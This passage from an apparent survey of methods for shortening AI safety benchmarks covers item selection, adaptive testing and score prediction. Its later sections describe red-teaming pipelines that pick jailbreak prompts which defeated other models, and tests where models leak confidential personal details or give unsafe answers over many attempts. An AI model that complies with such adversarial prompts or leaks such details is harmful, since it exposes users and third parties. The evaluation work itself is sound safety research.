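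Metabench, a related method from capability testing, divides the range of abilities into as many groups as the test will have items and takes the most informative item for each group. According to *Scales++* (2025), its item parameters came from the results of more than 5,000 models, far more than the 19 to 72 calibration models per benchmark that Spagliardi and colleagues had.

Item parameters estimated from so few models are noisy. One remedy is to average an item's information over the plausible values of its parameters instead of using only the best estimate. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested this on capability benchmarks. For subsets of 100 items or more, averaging recovered the full ranking better than best estimates did in eight of ten configurations, but neither method reliably beat random choice at any length. The paper attributes this to the target ranking coming from the same fitted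 model as the item parameters, so that almost any reasonable subset could recover it. If this plausible explanation is right, the test can't show whether the information rules are any good.

### Choosing representative or divisive items

Anchor Points is a method that looks for items that can stand in for others. It came from capability testing, where it used the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Safety testers often can't get these from commercial models, so Spagliardi and colleagues wrote a simpler version that needs only the response matrix:

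1. For each pair of items, calculate the correlation between their columns and subtract it from 1. The result is the distance between them, which is 0 for identical columns.
2. Choose the number of items to keep, k.
3. Find the k items that minimise the total distance from every item to its nearest chosen item.
4. Weight each chosen item by the number of items it represents.

In the invented response matrix near the start, items 2 and 5 had identical columns, so this method would let one represent both. Each chosen item is weighted by the share of the suite it represents. If 90 items in a suite behave alike and ten others behave differently, the item chosen from the first group gets a weight of 0.9 and the item from the second gets 0.1, so a model that passes only the first item scores 90%. Unlike choosing items by information, this keeps the short test's score roughly comparable with the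 full one.

A 20-item test chosen this way may not include every item from the 10-item test, so a tester who lengthens the test partway through may have to replace items as well as add them.

DISCO, also from capability testing, looks for items on which models disagree. The simplified version for safety ranks each item by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of calibration models that responded safely. Entropy is 1 when the models split evenly, 0.47 when 90% pass and 0.08 when 99% pass. The tester keeps the items with the highest values.

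This method needs no fitted model and takes minutes. But the formula uses only how many models passed, not which ones, so an item that the safer half of the models pass gets the same value as one that a random half pass. A confusing multiple-choice question can therefore look ideal because models more or less guess on it. Near-duplicates also get nearly the same entropy, so if the method keeps one, it tends to keep the others.

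### Selecting by text alone

All the methods described so far need results from calibration models. Someone with a new private suite has no such results, and may want to choose items using only the prompts.

One option is to choose prompts that cover the suite well. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, used a measure called facility location, from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. Each prompt in the suite gets a score equal to its similarity to the closest chosen prompt, and the aim is to make the sum of these scores as large as possible:

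coverage = Σ (highest similarity to any chosen prompt)

Suppose a suite has three prompts about drugs, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and two about scams, with a similarity of 0.7. The similarity between a drug prompt and a scam prompt is 0.1. Choosing one drug prompt gives a coverage of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.8. A second drug prompt would add only 0.2, while a scam prompt would add 1.5, so the method chooses a scam prompt next.

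Yao and colleagues tried this on 35 capability benchmarks with 18 models. They chose 80 prompts from about 61,000 and predicted the models' overall scores with an average error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random choice. Several other ways of spreading the choice across the embeddings did worse than random, as did choosing the hardest prompts. A diverse subset is therefore not necessarily a good one, and the details of the method matter. Their method also involved some calibration, because they used results from 12 models to tune how much of the similarity table to keep.

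They also found that item descriptions learned from responses were unstable with so few models. When they learned the descriptions from different groups of 12 models, the correlation between the resulting similarities was as low as 0.30 on one benchmark. Text embeddings don't change with the choice of models, which is the main argument for using them when calibration data is scarce.

*Consistent and Distinctive* treats selection as a graph problem. Each prompt is a point, lines join certain pairs, and an algorithm looks for the largest set of points with no lines between them. If the lines join similar prompts, the result is a large set with no near-duplicates. This is the paper's stated aim, but it defines lines as joining prompts whose distance is above a threshold, which would produce a set of similar prompts. It is unclear which kind of set the experiments produced.

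At the paper's recommended setting, the subsets kept between 55% and 63% of the prompts and had an average rank agreement of 0.99 with the full benchmark. The paper did not compare them with random subsets, and a random subset of more than half the prompts would probably come close to the same agreement. The method may still be useful for removing repeats, but this result is poor evidence that it chooses good prompts.

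No safety study has compared these text methods with random choice the way Spagliardi and colleagues did for the response methods. The text methods may also do worse on safety prompts, where similar wording can express very different requests.

### Predicting the full score from the selected items

The choice of items is only half of the method. A tester also has to turn the results into a score, and an average of the selected items may be a poor guess at the score on the full suite. Regression can learn the conversion from the calibration models:

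predicted full score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here each x is 1 if the model passed that item and 0 if it didn't, and the weights w are those that best predict the calibration models' full scores. With 30 models and 50 items there are more weights than models, so many sets of weights would fit perfectly. Ridge regression deals with this by penalising large weights.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, argue that this step has had too little attention. On capability benchmarks scored right or wrong, they improved existing methods, including Anchor Points, by keeping the selected items and replacing the weighted average with a form of ridge regression that also accounts for pairs of items.

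They also propose a way of selecting items, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first item is the one with the most mutual information with the full score. Each later item is the one with the highest value of

(mutual information with the full score) / (average mutual information with the items already chosen)

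An item with the same column as a chosen item has a large denominator, so the method ranks it low. Among the rules here that choose items one by one from responses, only this one directly penalises an item for repeating another.

With 30 or 50 calibration models, this selection combined with the regression gave the best predictions on the right-or-wrong benchmarks. With very few models, the selection was poor at identifying the informative items, and choosing representative items gave lower errors. Many safety testers will have very few calibration models, so they may do better with a method like Anchor Points, followed by ridge regression.

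Regression pulls predictions towards the middle, so it underestimates the best models and overestimates the worst. This is especially awkward for safety evaluation, where a new flagship model is often much better or worse than the calibration models. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets on such models, which may pass or fail every selected item.

### Results on safety benchmarks

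Spagliardi and colleagues compared the response methods with random choice on six benchmarks. The table gives the average rank agreement on the ten held-out models, at the length where adaptive testing first reached 0.90. Adaptive testing never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the length given there is the last one before random choice caught up with it.

| Method | AIR-Bench, 6 items | Anthropic Red Team, 51 | HarmBench, 17 | SafetyBench, 68 | SimpleSafetyTests, 20 | WMDP (biology), 78 |
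|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total information | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Greedy rule | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Greedy rule with quotas | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Anchor Points | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| DISCO | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Random choice | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

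Careful selection helped most on AIR-Bench. Six items chosen by the greedy rule gave a rank agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With ten models, this means a model's rank is typically off by about 1.4 places under the greedy rule and 2.1 under random choice. The advantage shrank quickly as the subset grew. With 38 items the agreement was 0.95 for the greedy rule and 0.93 for random choice, and by about 50 items the two were essentially equal.

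Spagliardi and colleagues explain that AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminating items. The greedy rule soon uses them up and has to continue with less discriminating ones, while a growing random subset picks up some of the highly discriminating items by chance. If 50 random items out of 5,694 rank models almost as well as the full set, evaluators can exploit most of the benchmark's redundancy without IRT.

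Choosing items by total information did worse than random choice on four of the six benchmarks. Its worst result relative to random was on Anthropic Red Team, where most models score above 0.95. A possible reason, as in the worked example, is that the rule can fill most of the test with items that suit one group of models and barely measure the others.

Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT methods such as the greedy rule are generally more reliable than Anchor Points and DISCO for very short tests. Their results support this only weakly. At the lengths in the table, Anchor Points beat the greedy rule on four of the six benchmarks, though two of those margins were only 0.01. The version with quotas beat random choice on five benchmarks, more than any other method. Six benchmarks are too few to show which method is best, but the results give a reason to prefer methods that spread their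 choices rather than take the top of a list.

On HarmBench, random choice did about as well as the other methods. With 17 items it reached 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the greedy rule and 0.94 for Anchor Points. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that HarmBench is easy to compress because the models differ little on it, but this seems backwards. With 17 random items, a safety score of 80% has a standard error of about 10 points, so a random subset is unlikely to rank models well unless their scores are widely spread. A wide spread would also explain why careful selection improved so little on random choice.

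SafetyBench is the clearest exception to the case for choosing informative items. Random choice reached a rank agreement of 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed. With more than 3,000 items, it reached 0.97, while the greedy rule reached only 0.82. Careful selection helped only on very short tests. With 19 items, the IRT methods reached about 0.71 and random choice about 0.46.

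The most likely explanation is the small number of calibration models. SafetyBench had 19, and the greedy rule chose among 11,435 items, so thousands of items will look discriminating by chance. Guessing on multiple-choice questions adds more noise. The items with the highest estimated discrimination may also come disproportionately from a few of the benchmark's seven categories. Quotas by difficulty raised the agreement at 68 items from 0.68 to 0.84, which is consistent with the plain greedy rule having chosen too narrow a set.

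But WMDP also had 19 calibration models, and the greedy rule performed almost the same as random choice there. WMDP has about a ninth as many items as SafetyBench and covers a single subject. Running SafetyBench on another 50 models would show how much of the exception is due to the small sample of models. This would cost less than $200 at the price Spagliardi and colleagues paid.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, building one 25-item test for each of their three factors and predicting full scores with a regression fitted on the calibration models. They compared each test with random subsets that had the same number of items from each benchmark and used the same regression, so any difference in error comes only from the choice of items. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

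| Test | Error, selected items | Error, random items | Rank agreement, selected | Rank agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selection reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness, 15% for truthfulness and 3% for contextual harm. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 25 selected items were as accurate as about 43 random ones for refusal strictness, 34 for truthfulness and 27 for contextual harm. The true equivalents are probably somewhat higher, because part of the error comes from the regression and won't shrink at that rate, but selection still seems to save tens of items rather than thousands.

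The result was similar for a combined score over all eight benchmarks. The fixed test beat random selection at sizes from 10 to 50 items, but random selection was better at larger sizes.

Separate tests also worked better than a single mixed one. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks, rank agreement on TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60. A tester who wants to report several scores should therefore select items for each score separately.

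Some benchmarks may not shorten well by any method. *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford student project by Ramprasath, compared several selection rules on 1,000 items from BBQ, a test of social bias. With 5% of the items, rank agreement was 0.42 when items were chosen by information and 0.31 when they were chosen at random. With 20%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.58. The project did not hold out any models, which should have inflated the results for the selected items, but their rank agreement was still low.

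He attributes this to BBQ testing many different biases, which no small set of items can represent. The evidence is mixed. He writes that abilities on BBQ correlate only weakly with abilities on the other benchmarks, but his correlation matrix shows values between 0.85 and 0.88 for four of the five. He also had only 42 models, and some fitted discriminations were above 100, which is a sign of an unstable fit. BBQ may be hard to shorten, but it would take a better study to show that it can't be done.

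### When careful selection is worth the cost

A tester who has to pay for calibration runs should compare careful selection with a random subset, since the full suite is no longer the realistic alternative. Each later model then saves only the difference in length between the selected subset and a random subset that ranks equally well. The number of later models needed to recover the cost is

(calibration models × items in the suite) / (items saved per later model)

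A higher price per item raises the cost and the saving by the same factor, so it doesn't change the number of models needed to break even.

On AIR-Bench, six selected items reached a rank agreement of 0.88, and random selection needed no more than 38 to exceed that level. Careful selection therefore saved at most 32 items per model. Calibrating on 20 models would take 113,880 responses, so careful selection would reduce the total number of responses only after more than 3,500 later models had been tested.

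Smaller suites take fewer runs to calibrate, but a selected subset may still not save enough runs to make up for them. Suppose a company has 440 private agent tasks, and 40 selected tasks rank agents as well as 80 random ones. Calibrating on 20 agents would take 8,800 task runs, and the selected tasks would save 40 runs per agent after that, so the company would have to test 220 more agents to break even. Few companies will test that many before they need to replace the tasks.

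If the results already exist, the only computing left is the selection itself, which takes little time. Spagliardi and colleagues ran all their fits and selections in one to two hours on ordinary processors. AIMS's *AIR-Bench 2024*, a page from a Stanford research lab, offers item-level results for 66 models, taken from the benchmark's own leaderboard. A company may also have tested its earlier models on the full suite for other reasons. The tester still needs to know whether those models are similar enough to the ones being ranked.

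A tester can often gain more by first fixing the score than by choosing items carefully. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing OR-Bench-Hard in the combined score raised the rank agreement of 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82. None of their selection methods improved on random choice by as much. The change required no extra responses, but the combined score then measures strictness.

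For most chat suites, I therefore expect it will be hard to do better than removing the repeats, dividing the remaining items by type of harm, and drawing a few hundred at random.

Using 50 random AIR-Bench items instead of six selected ones adds about a dollar per model, even with GPT-5.5 responding and Opus 4.6 judging. Careful selection makes more sense for agent tasks that cost several dollars each, if the test must be shorter than about 50 items and calibration results already exist.

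## Choosing items one at a time for each model

A fixed subset gives every model the same items, so part of a very safe model's test consists of prompts it was certain to refuse. Adaptive testing instead chooses each model's next item based on its responses so far. It needs a fitted response model, because the tester has to know every item's discrimination and difficulty in advance.

### The adaptive loop

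1. Start with an ability estimate of 0, the average for the calibration models.
2. From the items the model hasn't had yet, give it the one with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
3. Have the judge label the response.
4. Re-estimate the ability from all the responses so far.
5. Return to step 2, unless the budget has run out or the estimate is precise enough.

Step 4 solves the same equation as for a full benchmark, θ = Σ a(x − P), but the sum covers only the items given so far. A computer solves it by repeating this correction until the estimate stops moving:

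new θ = old θ + (Σ a(x − P) − old θ) / (1 + ΣI)

Here I is each item's information at the old θ. The precision of the final estimate is

standard error = 1 / √(1 + ΣI)

The 1 in both formulas comes from assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error before the first response is also 1. This assumption also keeps the ability estimate finite when a model passes its first few items.

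Suppose a benchmark has six items. Five have a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The sixth has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. A hypothetical model takes four of the six items.

| Step | Difficulty of the item given | Response | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | safe | 0.90 | 0.65 |
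| 3 | 1 | unsafe | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.5 | unsafe | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Before step 4, the estimate is 0.64. The model gets the item with difficulty 1.5 next because it would give 0.52 units of information. The sixth item's difficulty is almost equal to the estimate, but it discriminates weakly and would give only 0.25 units. The model fails the harder item, which hardly changes the estimate because the model had only a 15% chance of passing. A pass would have raised the estimate to 1.06.

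With four items, the standard error is half the spread between models. Reducing it to 0.3 would take at least 11 items with a discrimination of 2, even if every item's difficulty matched the model's ability perfectly.

### From human tests to language models

Examiners did something similar by hand in Alfred Binet's early intelligence tests. They guessed a child's level, asked questions at that level, and moved to harder or easier ones depending on the answers. Computers made it practical to choose each question with a formula, and in the early 1970s the psychologist David Weiss ran adaptive tests on a minicomputer. According to eSchool News (2020), an adaptive test takes about half as long as an equally accurate conventional one.

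Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models in training in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their version, Fluid Benchmarking, runs the loop above on a 2PL model fitted to the public results of 102 language models. They tested it on six capability benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six language models.

One test measured how well a short run on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 10.1 places for Fluid Benchmarking and 20.0 for random items. With 500 items, the average errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

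With ten items, more than half of the reduction in error came from 2PL scoring. When Hofmann and colleagues scored random items with the 2PL, the error fell from 20.0 to 14.1. Adaptive choice did more to make scores stable. With 100 adaptively chosen items, scores varied about a third as much from one checkpoint to the next as they did with random items, while 2PL scoring alone barely reduced the variation.

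Adaptive testing is well suited to tracking a model during training, because the model starts out close to random and ends up quite capable, and no single short list of items suits both stages. The number of items needed to reach a fixed precision also changes during training. For one model, it was about 20 early on and over 80 midway.

Adaptive selection also selected fewer faulty questions. A random set of 100 items from the benchmark MMLU contained an average of 0.75 questions with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Avoiding items that discriminate poorly helps when the answer key is wrong, but not when the most capable models actually fail the item.

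*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system, ATLAS, built using results from more than 3,000 models. It gives each model at least 30 items and stops once the standard error reaches a target. On the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag, it needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items to reach a target of 0.1.

But the resulting estimates differed from the full-benchmark ones by an average of 0.157, about twice the 0.08 that a standard error of 0.1 implies. Part of the gap may arise because ATLAS used one formula for the short test and another for the full benchmark. The standard error also leaves out uncertainty in the item parameters, which are always estimates. On TruthfulQA the average difference was only 0.064, so the problem isn't universal, but a tester who calibrates on 70 models should expect the true error to be larger than the calculated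 one.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety benchmarks. The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach a rank agreement of 0.90 with the full benchmark on held-out models. They tried only certain test lengths, so the actual minimums may be slightly lower.

| Benchmark | Adaptive items needed | Share of benchmark | Rank agreement of random items at that length | Longest test before random choice caught up |
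|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.73 | 38 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 4% | 0.92 | 9 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 | 20% | 0.75 | 63 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 5% | 0.78 | 260 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 6% | 0.86 | 234 |
| SafetyBench | not reached by 3,000 | over 26% | 0.97 | 68 |

The 99.9% saving comes from the AIR-Bench result. These figures are from the September 2026 version of the paper. The conference abstract gives 99.7%, which corresponds to about 17 items instead of six.

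Six items are enough only for a coarse ranking. Six responses can combine in 64 ways, so the test can give at most 64 different ability estimates, however many models take it. Its rank agreement was 0.91, which means a model is typically off by about 1.2 places out of ten. That would be accurate enough to tell a careless model from a careful one, but not to determine which of two good models is safer.

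The result on Anthropic Red Team is more impressive because nearly all models score above 0.95 on it, and random items did much worse until the test was several times longer. Adaptive testing gave no advantage on HarmBench and failed on SafetyBench, where it reached only 0.82 with 3,000 items.

On SafetyBench, random items reached 0.97 whether Spagliardi and colleagues scored them as a plain percentage or with the 2PL. So the fitted parameters were good enough for turning responses into a ranking, but choosing items by those parameters made the ranking worse. This supports the explanation that 19 calibration models were too few to identify the most discriminating items.

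Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how closely a short test reproduced full safety scores. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones, with a rank agreement of 0.92 to 0.94. At 25 items, the advantage shrank to 4–21%. By 50 items, random choice matched or beat adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

The reported saving of 97 to 99% is correct when ten items are compared with the full benchmarks. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, though, ten adaptively chosen items were about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. For chat prompts, running the extra 5 to 13 items costs a few cents per model.

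The gain was larger for a combined score over all eight benchmarks, with the OR-Bench-Hard score reversed. For this combined score, random choice needed about 55 items to match the error of 25 adaptively chosen ones, which is close to the halving of test length that people report for human tests. Past 100 items, the two methods were hard to tell apart.

The reversal helps adaptive tests as well as random ones. For a combined score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, it raised the rank agreement of 25 adaptively chosen items from 0.79 to 0.96.

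Adaptive testing had only a small lead over a well-chosen fixed subset. At the lengths in the table, the greedy rule from the previous section was never more than 0.05 behind. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive testing when accuracy matters most and a fixed subset when simplicity and comparability do. Given their results, the fixed subset is the better choice for most testers of finished chat models. The case for adaptive testing is stronger when a developer tracks a model through safety training, because the same test must measure both an unsafe early checkpoint and a much safer late one.

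### A different test for every model

In an adaptive test that is working well, each model fails about half of its later items, because items it has about an even chance of passing give the most information. The percentage it passes therefore means very little, and a tester can compare models only by their ability estimates.

A tester who needs an ordinary safety score has to predict the missing responses:

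predicted safety score = (safe responses given + Σ P over the items not given) / (items in the benchmark)

Li and colleagues used this approach on capability benchmarks and were off by an average of about 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. That error would matter little on AIR-Bench, but it would obscure the differences on Anthropic Red Team, where most models lie within five points of one another.

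Rankings are also harder to explain, because a developer who disputes a low rank can't compare two models prompt by prompt. In ATLAS, two models' tests had only 11 to 23% of their items in common. The low overlap is partly deliberate, since ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items to avoid reusing the same few. This makes the test harder to memorise, but running the same model twice can produce two different tests.

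The loop doesn't account for subject matter either. If the sharpest items all concern drugs, a model may get a test about drugs. A tester can add quotas by type of harm, much as designers of tests for people set quotas by content. Neither safety study used such quotas in its adaptive test.

Adaptive testing needs as much upfront calibration as a carefully chosen fixed subset, and its item parameters go out of date in the same way.

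### When an early response is misjudged

A wrong label early in an adaptive test does more damage than in a fixed test, because it also affects which items come next. Suppose a very safe model takes the six-item benchmark above and responds safely every time, but the judge labels its first response unsafe.

| Responses so far | Estimate with correct labels | Estimate with the first label wrong |
|---|---|---|
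| 1 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

After four items, the error has lowered the model's estimate by 0.92, nearly a standard deviation. If the model had taken the same four items as in the correctly labelled run, with the first label still wrong, its estimate would have been 1.06. So the wrong label itself accounts for 0.55 of the drop, and the easier items that followed account for the other 0.37, because passing them raises a safe model's estimate only a little.

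A longer adaptive test helps correct for early errors, but not always enough. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that early mistakes could leave able students considerably underestimated even after 45 items. Lucky guesses by weak students did much less harm. If the same asymmetry holds for safety tests, the worst errors are safe responses labelled unsafe. The MLCommons jailbreak study found that language-model judges make this error more often than the opposite one.

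The remedy that Rulison and Loken favoured is a four-parameter model, which caps the probability of passing slightly below 1:

P(safe) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here c is the lowest possible probability of passing and d is the highest. With d = 0.98, even an extremely safe model has a 2% chance of an unsafe label on an easy item, so one such label lowers the estimate less than it would with d = 1. They also loosened the assumption that pulls estimates towards the average. Starting with less discriminating items worked almost as well.

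Estimating d for every safety item is probably too ambitious for now. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the four-parameter model to their eight benchmarks, it was never the preferred model, and fitting failed on several of them. A tester could instead set one value of d for the whole benchmark from the judge's known error rate. Having a person or a stronger judge check the first five labels for each model would be simpler still.

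An adaptive test can take a different path each time it is run, even with a perfect judge, because a model's responses to the same item vary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses again from 16 models and found that the typical model's label changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. They attribute part of the TruthfulQA figure to a judge that is sensitive to small changes in wording. At a rate of 25%, a ten-item test has about a 6% chance of getting the same ten labels twice. Both safety studies simulated their adaptive tests on one stored response per item, so their results don't include this variation.

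### Waiting for each label

An adaptive test can't choose its next item until the judge has labelled the previous response. With chat prompts and an automatic judge, the delay is a few seconds per item. With human judges, someone has to be available throughout the test. Ten agent tasks of two hours each would take 20 hours to run one after another, while a fixed test could run them all at once and finish in two hours.

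That is unfortunate, because saving a few items would save the most money on agent tasks. Multistage testing is a compromise that designers of human tests also use. It chooses a block of items, then chooses the next block once all the labels are in. With two blocks of five, the agent test would take four hours. Some items in each block would match the model less well than items chosen one at a time, but a single wrong label would have less influence on which items came next.

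## Choosing items to find the failures that remain

An adaptive test gives each model items it has about an even chance of passing. Someone searching for failures instead wants prompts that the model will probably fail, and the failures should differ from one another.

### Rewarding variety

Choosing only the prompts most likely to cause failures can produce a very narrow test. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) gave models confidential documents and six kinds of task that could lead them to leak personal details. The models leaked the details 93.9% of the time on average when asked to paraphrase the document, but 14.9% of the time when given a structured database query. A tester who ranked these prompts by their chance of failure would fill the test with paraphrasing tasks and repeatedly find the same weakness.

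Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, avoid this by separating failure cases from failure modes. A failure case is one bad response, while a failure mode is a recurring pattern of bad responses with a common cause. They value a search at

value = Σ min(nₖ, m)

where nₖ is the number of failures found for mode k and m is a cap. With a cap of 3, twenty failures of one kind are worth 3, and twelve failures spread evenly over four kinds are worth 12. The cap is higher than 1 because a single failure could be a fluke or a mistake by the judge.

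Huang and colleagues' program also uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Applied to kinds of prompt, its rule is

priority = failure rate so far + β√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts on all kinds, n is the number on this kind, and β sets how strongly the search favours kinds it has hardly tried. Suppose a model has failed 10 of 20 scam prompts and none of two drug prompts. With β = 1, scams have a priority of 0.89 and drugs 1.24, so the next prompt is about drugs. If the model passes two more drug prompts, the search returns to scams. Huang and colleagues tested their program on questions with known answers, so how well it works with a fallible safety judge is unknown.

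### Selecting prompts that defeated other models

A tester with no results for the model at hand has to guess which prompts it will fail. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, based the guess on four small open models, which they call development models:

1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Use existing attack methods and the development models to turn each request into many adversarial prompts, which together form the pool.
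3. Count how many of the development models each prompt defeats.
4. Keep 500 prompts according to a selection rule.
5. Give those 500 prompts to held-out models.

The study compared three selection rules with random choice. "Rank by success" keeps the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most development models. "Best per goal" cycles through the 200 requests, taking the most successful remaining prompt for each, until it has 500. The combined rule takes the most successful prompt for each request, then fills the other 300 places with the most successful prompts left, regardless of request.

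The table gives averages over ten held-out models for the version with single-message prompts. Effectiveness is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response. Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% margins of error don't overlap, shown here as a count out of 45. The last two columns measure diversity.

| Selection rule | Effectiveness | Pairs separated | Requests that succeeded at least once | Requests included |
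|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1% | 39 | 66.7% | 95% |
| Rank by success | 81.8% | 32 | 66.9% | 77.5% |
| Best per goal | 73.3% | 38 | 85.4% | 100% |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 | 81.0% | 100% |
| HarmBench as published | 18.4% | 34 | 18.4% | 100% |

Ranking by success produced about 409 unsafe responses per model, compared with 266 for random choice. But those responses came from about 134 of the 200 requests, about as many as with random choice, so the extra failures were repeats. "Best per goal" produced fewer unsafe responses, about 367, but they covered 171 requests, so it was the best of these rules for finding different failures.

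Random choice separated the most pairs of models. When nearly every model fails nearly every prompt, their scores are close together, just as they are when every model passes. The trade-off didn't appear in the version with longer conversations, where the combined rule separated 36 pairs, compared with 31 for random choice, and also drew far more unsafe responses.

Selection seems to have contributed more than any single attack method. Tests built from one method at a time had an effectiveness of 49 to 70%. Adding more development models and attack methods to the pool raised effectiveness further.

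Zhang and colleagues then gave the 500 prompts chosen by success to 13 held-out models, including larger models, specialised ones and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Ten of the 13 failed more often than the development models did on average, partly because the development models included Llama 2, which refuses unusually often. Zhang and colleagues write that every held-out model failed on more than 60% of the prompts, but in their check for bias towards model families, a held-out version of Llama 3 8B failed on only 7%. A set of prompts that most models fail on can therefore reveal very little about a model with unusual defences.

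### Filtering for difficulty, novelty and distance

SSP-Bench also builds a large pool and filters it, but it is meant to distinguish between models as well as find their failures. A language model writes the adversarial prompts for its safety test, based on documented incidents involving AI. QCRI, the Qatari institute that runs the test as SSPBench Safety, lists seven stages on its public page, including checks that drop vague or trivial prompts.

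Deniz and colleagues score the remaining candidates on four measures:

- difficulty, the share of models that fail the item;
- separability, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass;
- novelty, the embedding distance to the nearest item in existing benchmarks;
- diversity, the smallest embedding distance between any two selected items.

The program removes near-duplicates and then repeatedly adds the candidate with the highest weighted score, skipping any too close to an item already in the test. *AutoBencher* (2024) had already applied difficulty, separability and novelty, but to whole benchmarks. It counted a benchmark as novel if it ranked models differently from older benchmarks, whereas SSP-Bench compares only the text.

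The weights favour ranking, because separability has a weight of 5. If difficulty has a weight of 1, for example, an item that every model fails scores 1.0 on these two measures, the same as an item that only 20% of models fail. An item that 60% fail gets the highest score, 1.8.

An earlier filter can remove items that every model fails. According to QCRI, it drops candidates on which every model in a small panel readily complies. In the invented response matrix near the start, this would delete item 4, which exposed a weakness in all four models. The filter is reasonable because a request that every model answers may be harmless, but a tester searching for failures should have someone read these prompts before deleting them.

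The test does expose failures that older benchmarks missed. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, gave safe responses to less than 70% of its prompts, although they scored at least 93% on an older collection of safety tests. Part of that gap exists because the older score averages refusal tests with tests of offensive language in the output.

Deniz and colleagues also compared selection rules on the same pool. Their full rule separated 94.2% of model pairs by more than one percentage point, compared with 93.2% for difficulty alone and 85.2% for random choice. Difficulty alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over random choice. The comparison measured how well the selected items rank models, so it doesn't show how many additional failures the selection found.

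### Failures that a few attempts miss

A prompt can look safe because the tester tried it too few times. If a model fails a prompt with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in five attempts and an 86.7% chance in a hundred. It takes 149 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. A hidden failure is one that occurs on only some attempts and did not appear in the few that were made.

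Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common these are. They gave five small open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT without any attack. For each request, they collected one response from each model at the least random setting, then another 10,000 at a normal setting.

| Model | Requests that failed on the single response | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 |
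|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can also depend on the number of attempts per request. Llama 3.1 8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B until about 1,000 attempts, and on more after that.

Counts like these are very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would, over 10,000 attempts per prompt, flag 63% of safe prompts at least once. The Olmo result suggests that this judge errs less often. If its errors fall evenly across prompts, a false-alarm rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have flagged more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. False alarms at that rate can't explain the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B, unless the judge makes many more mistakes on Llama's responses. Someone should still read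 the flagged response before counting a failure that appeared once in thousands of attempts.

### Choosing which prompts to try again

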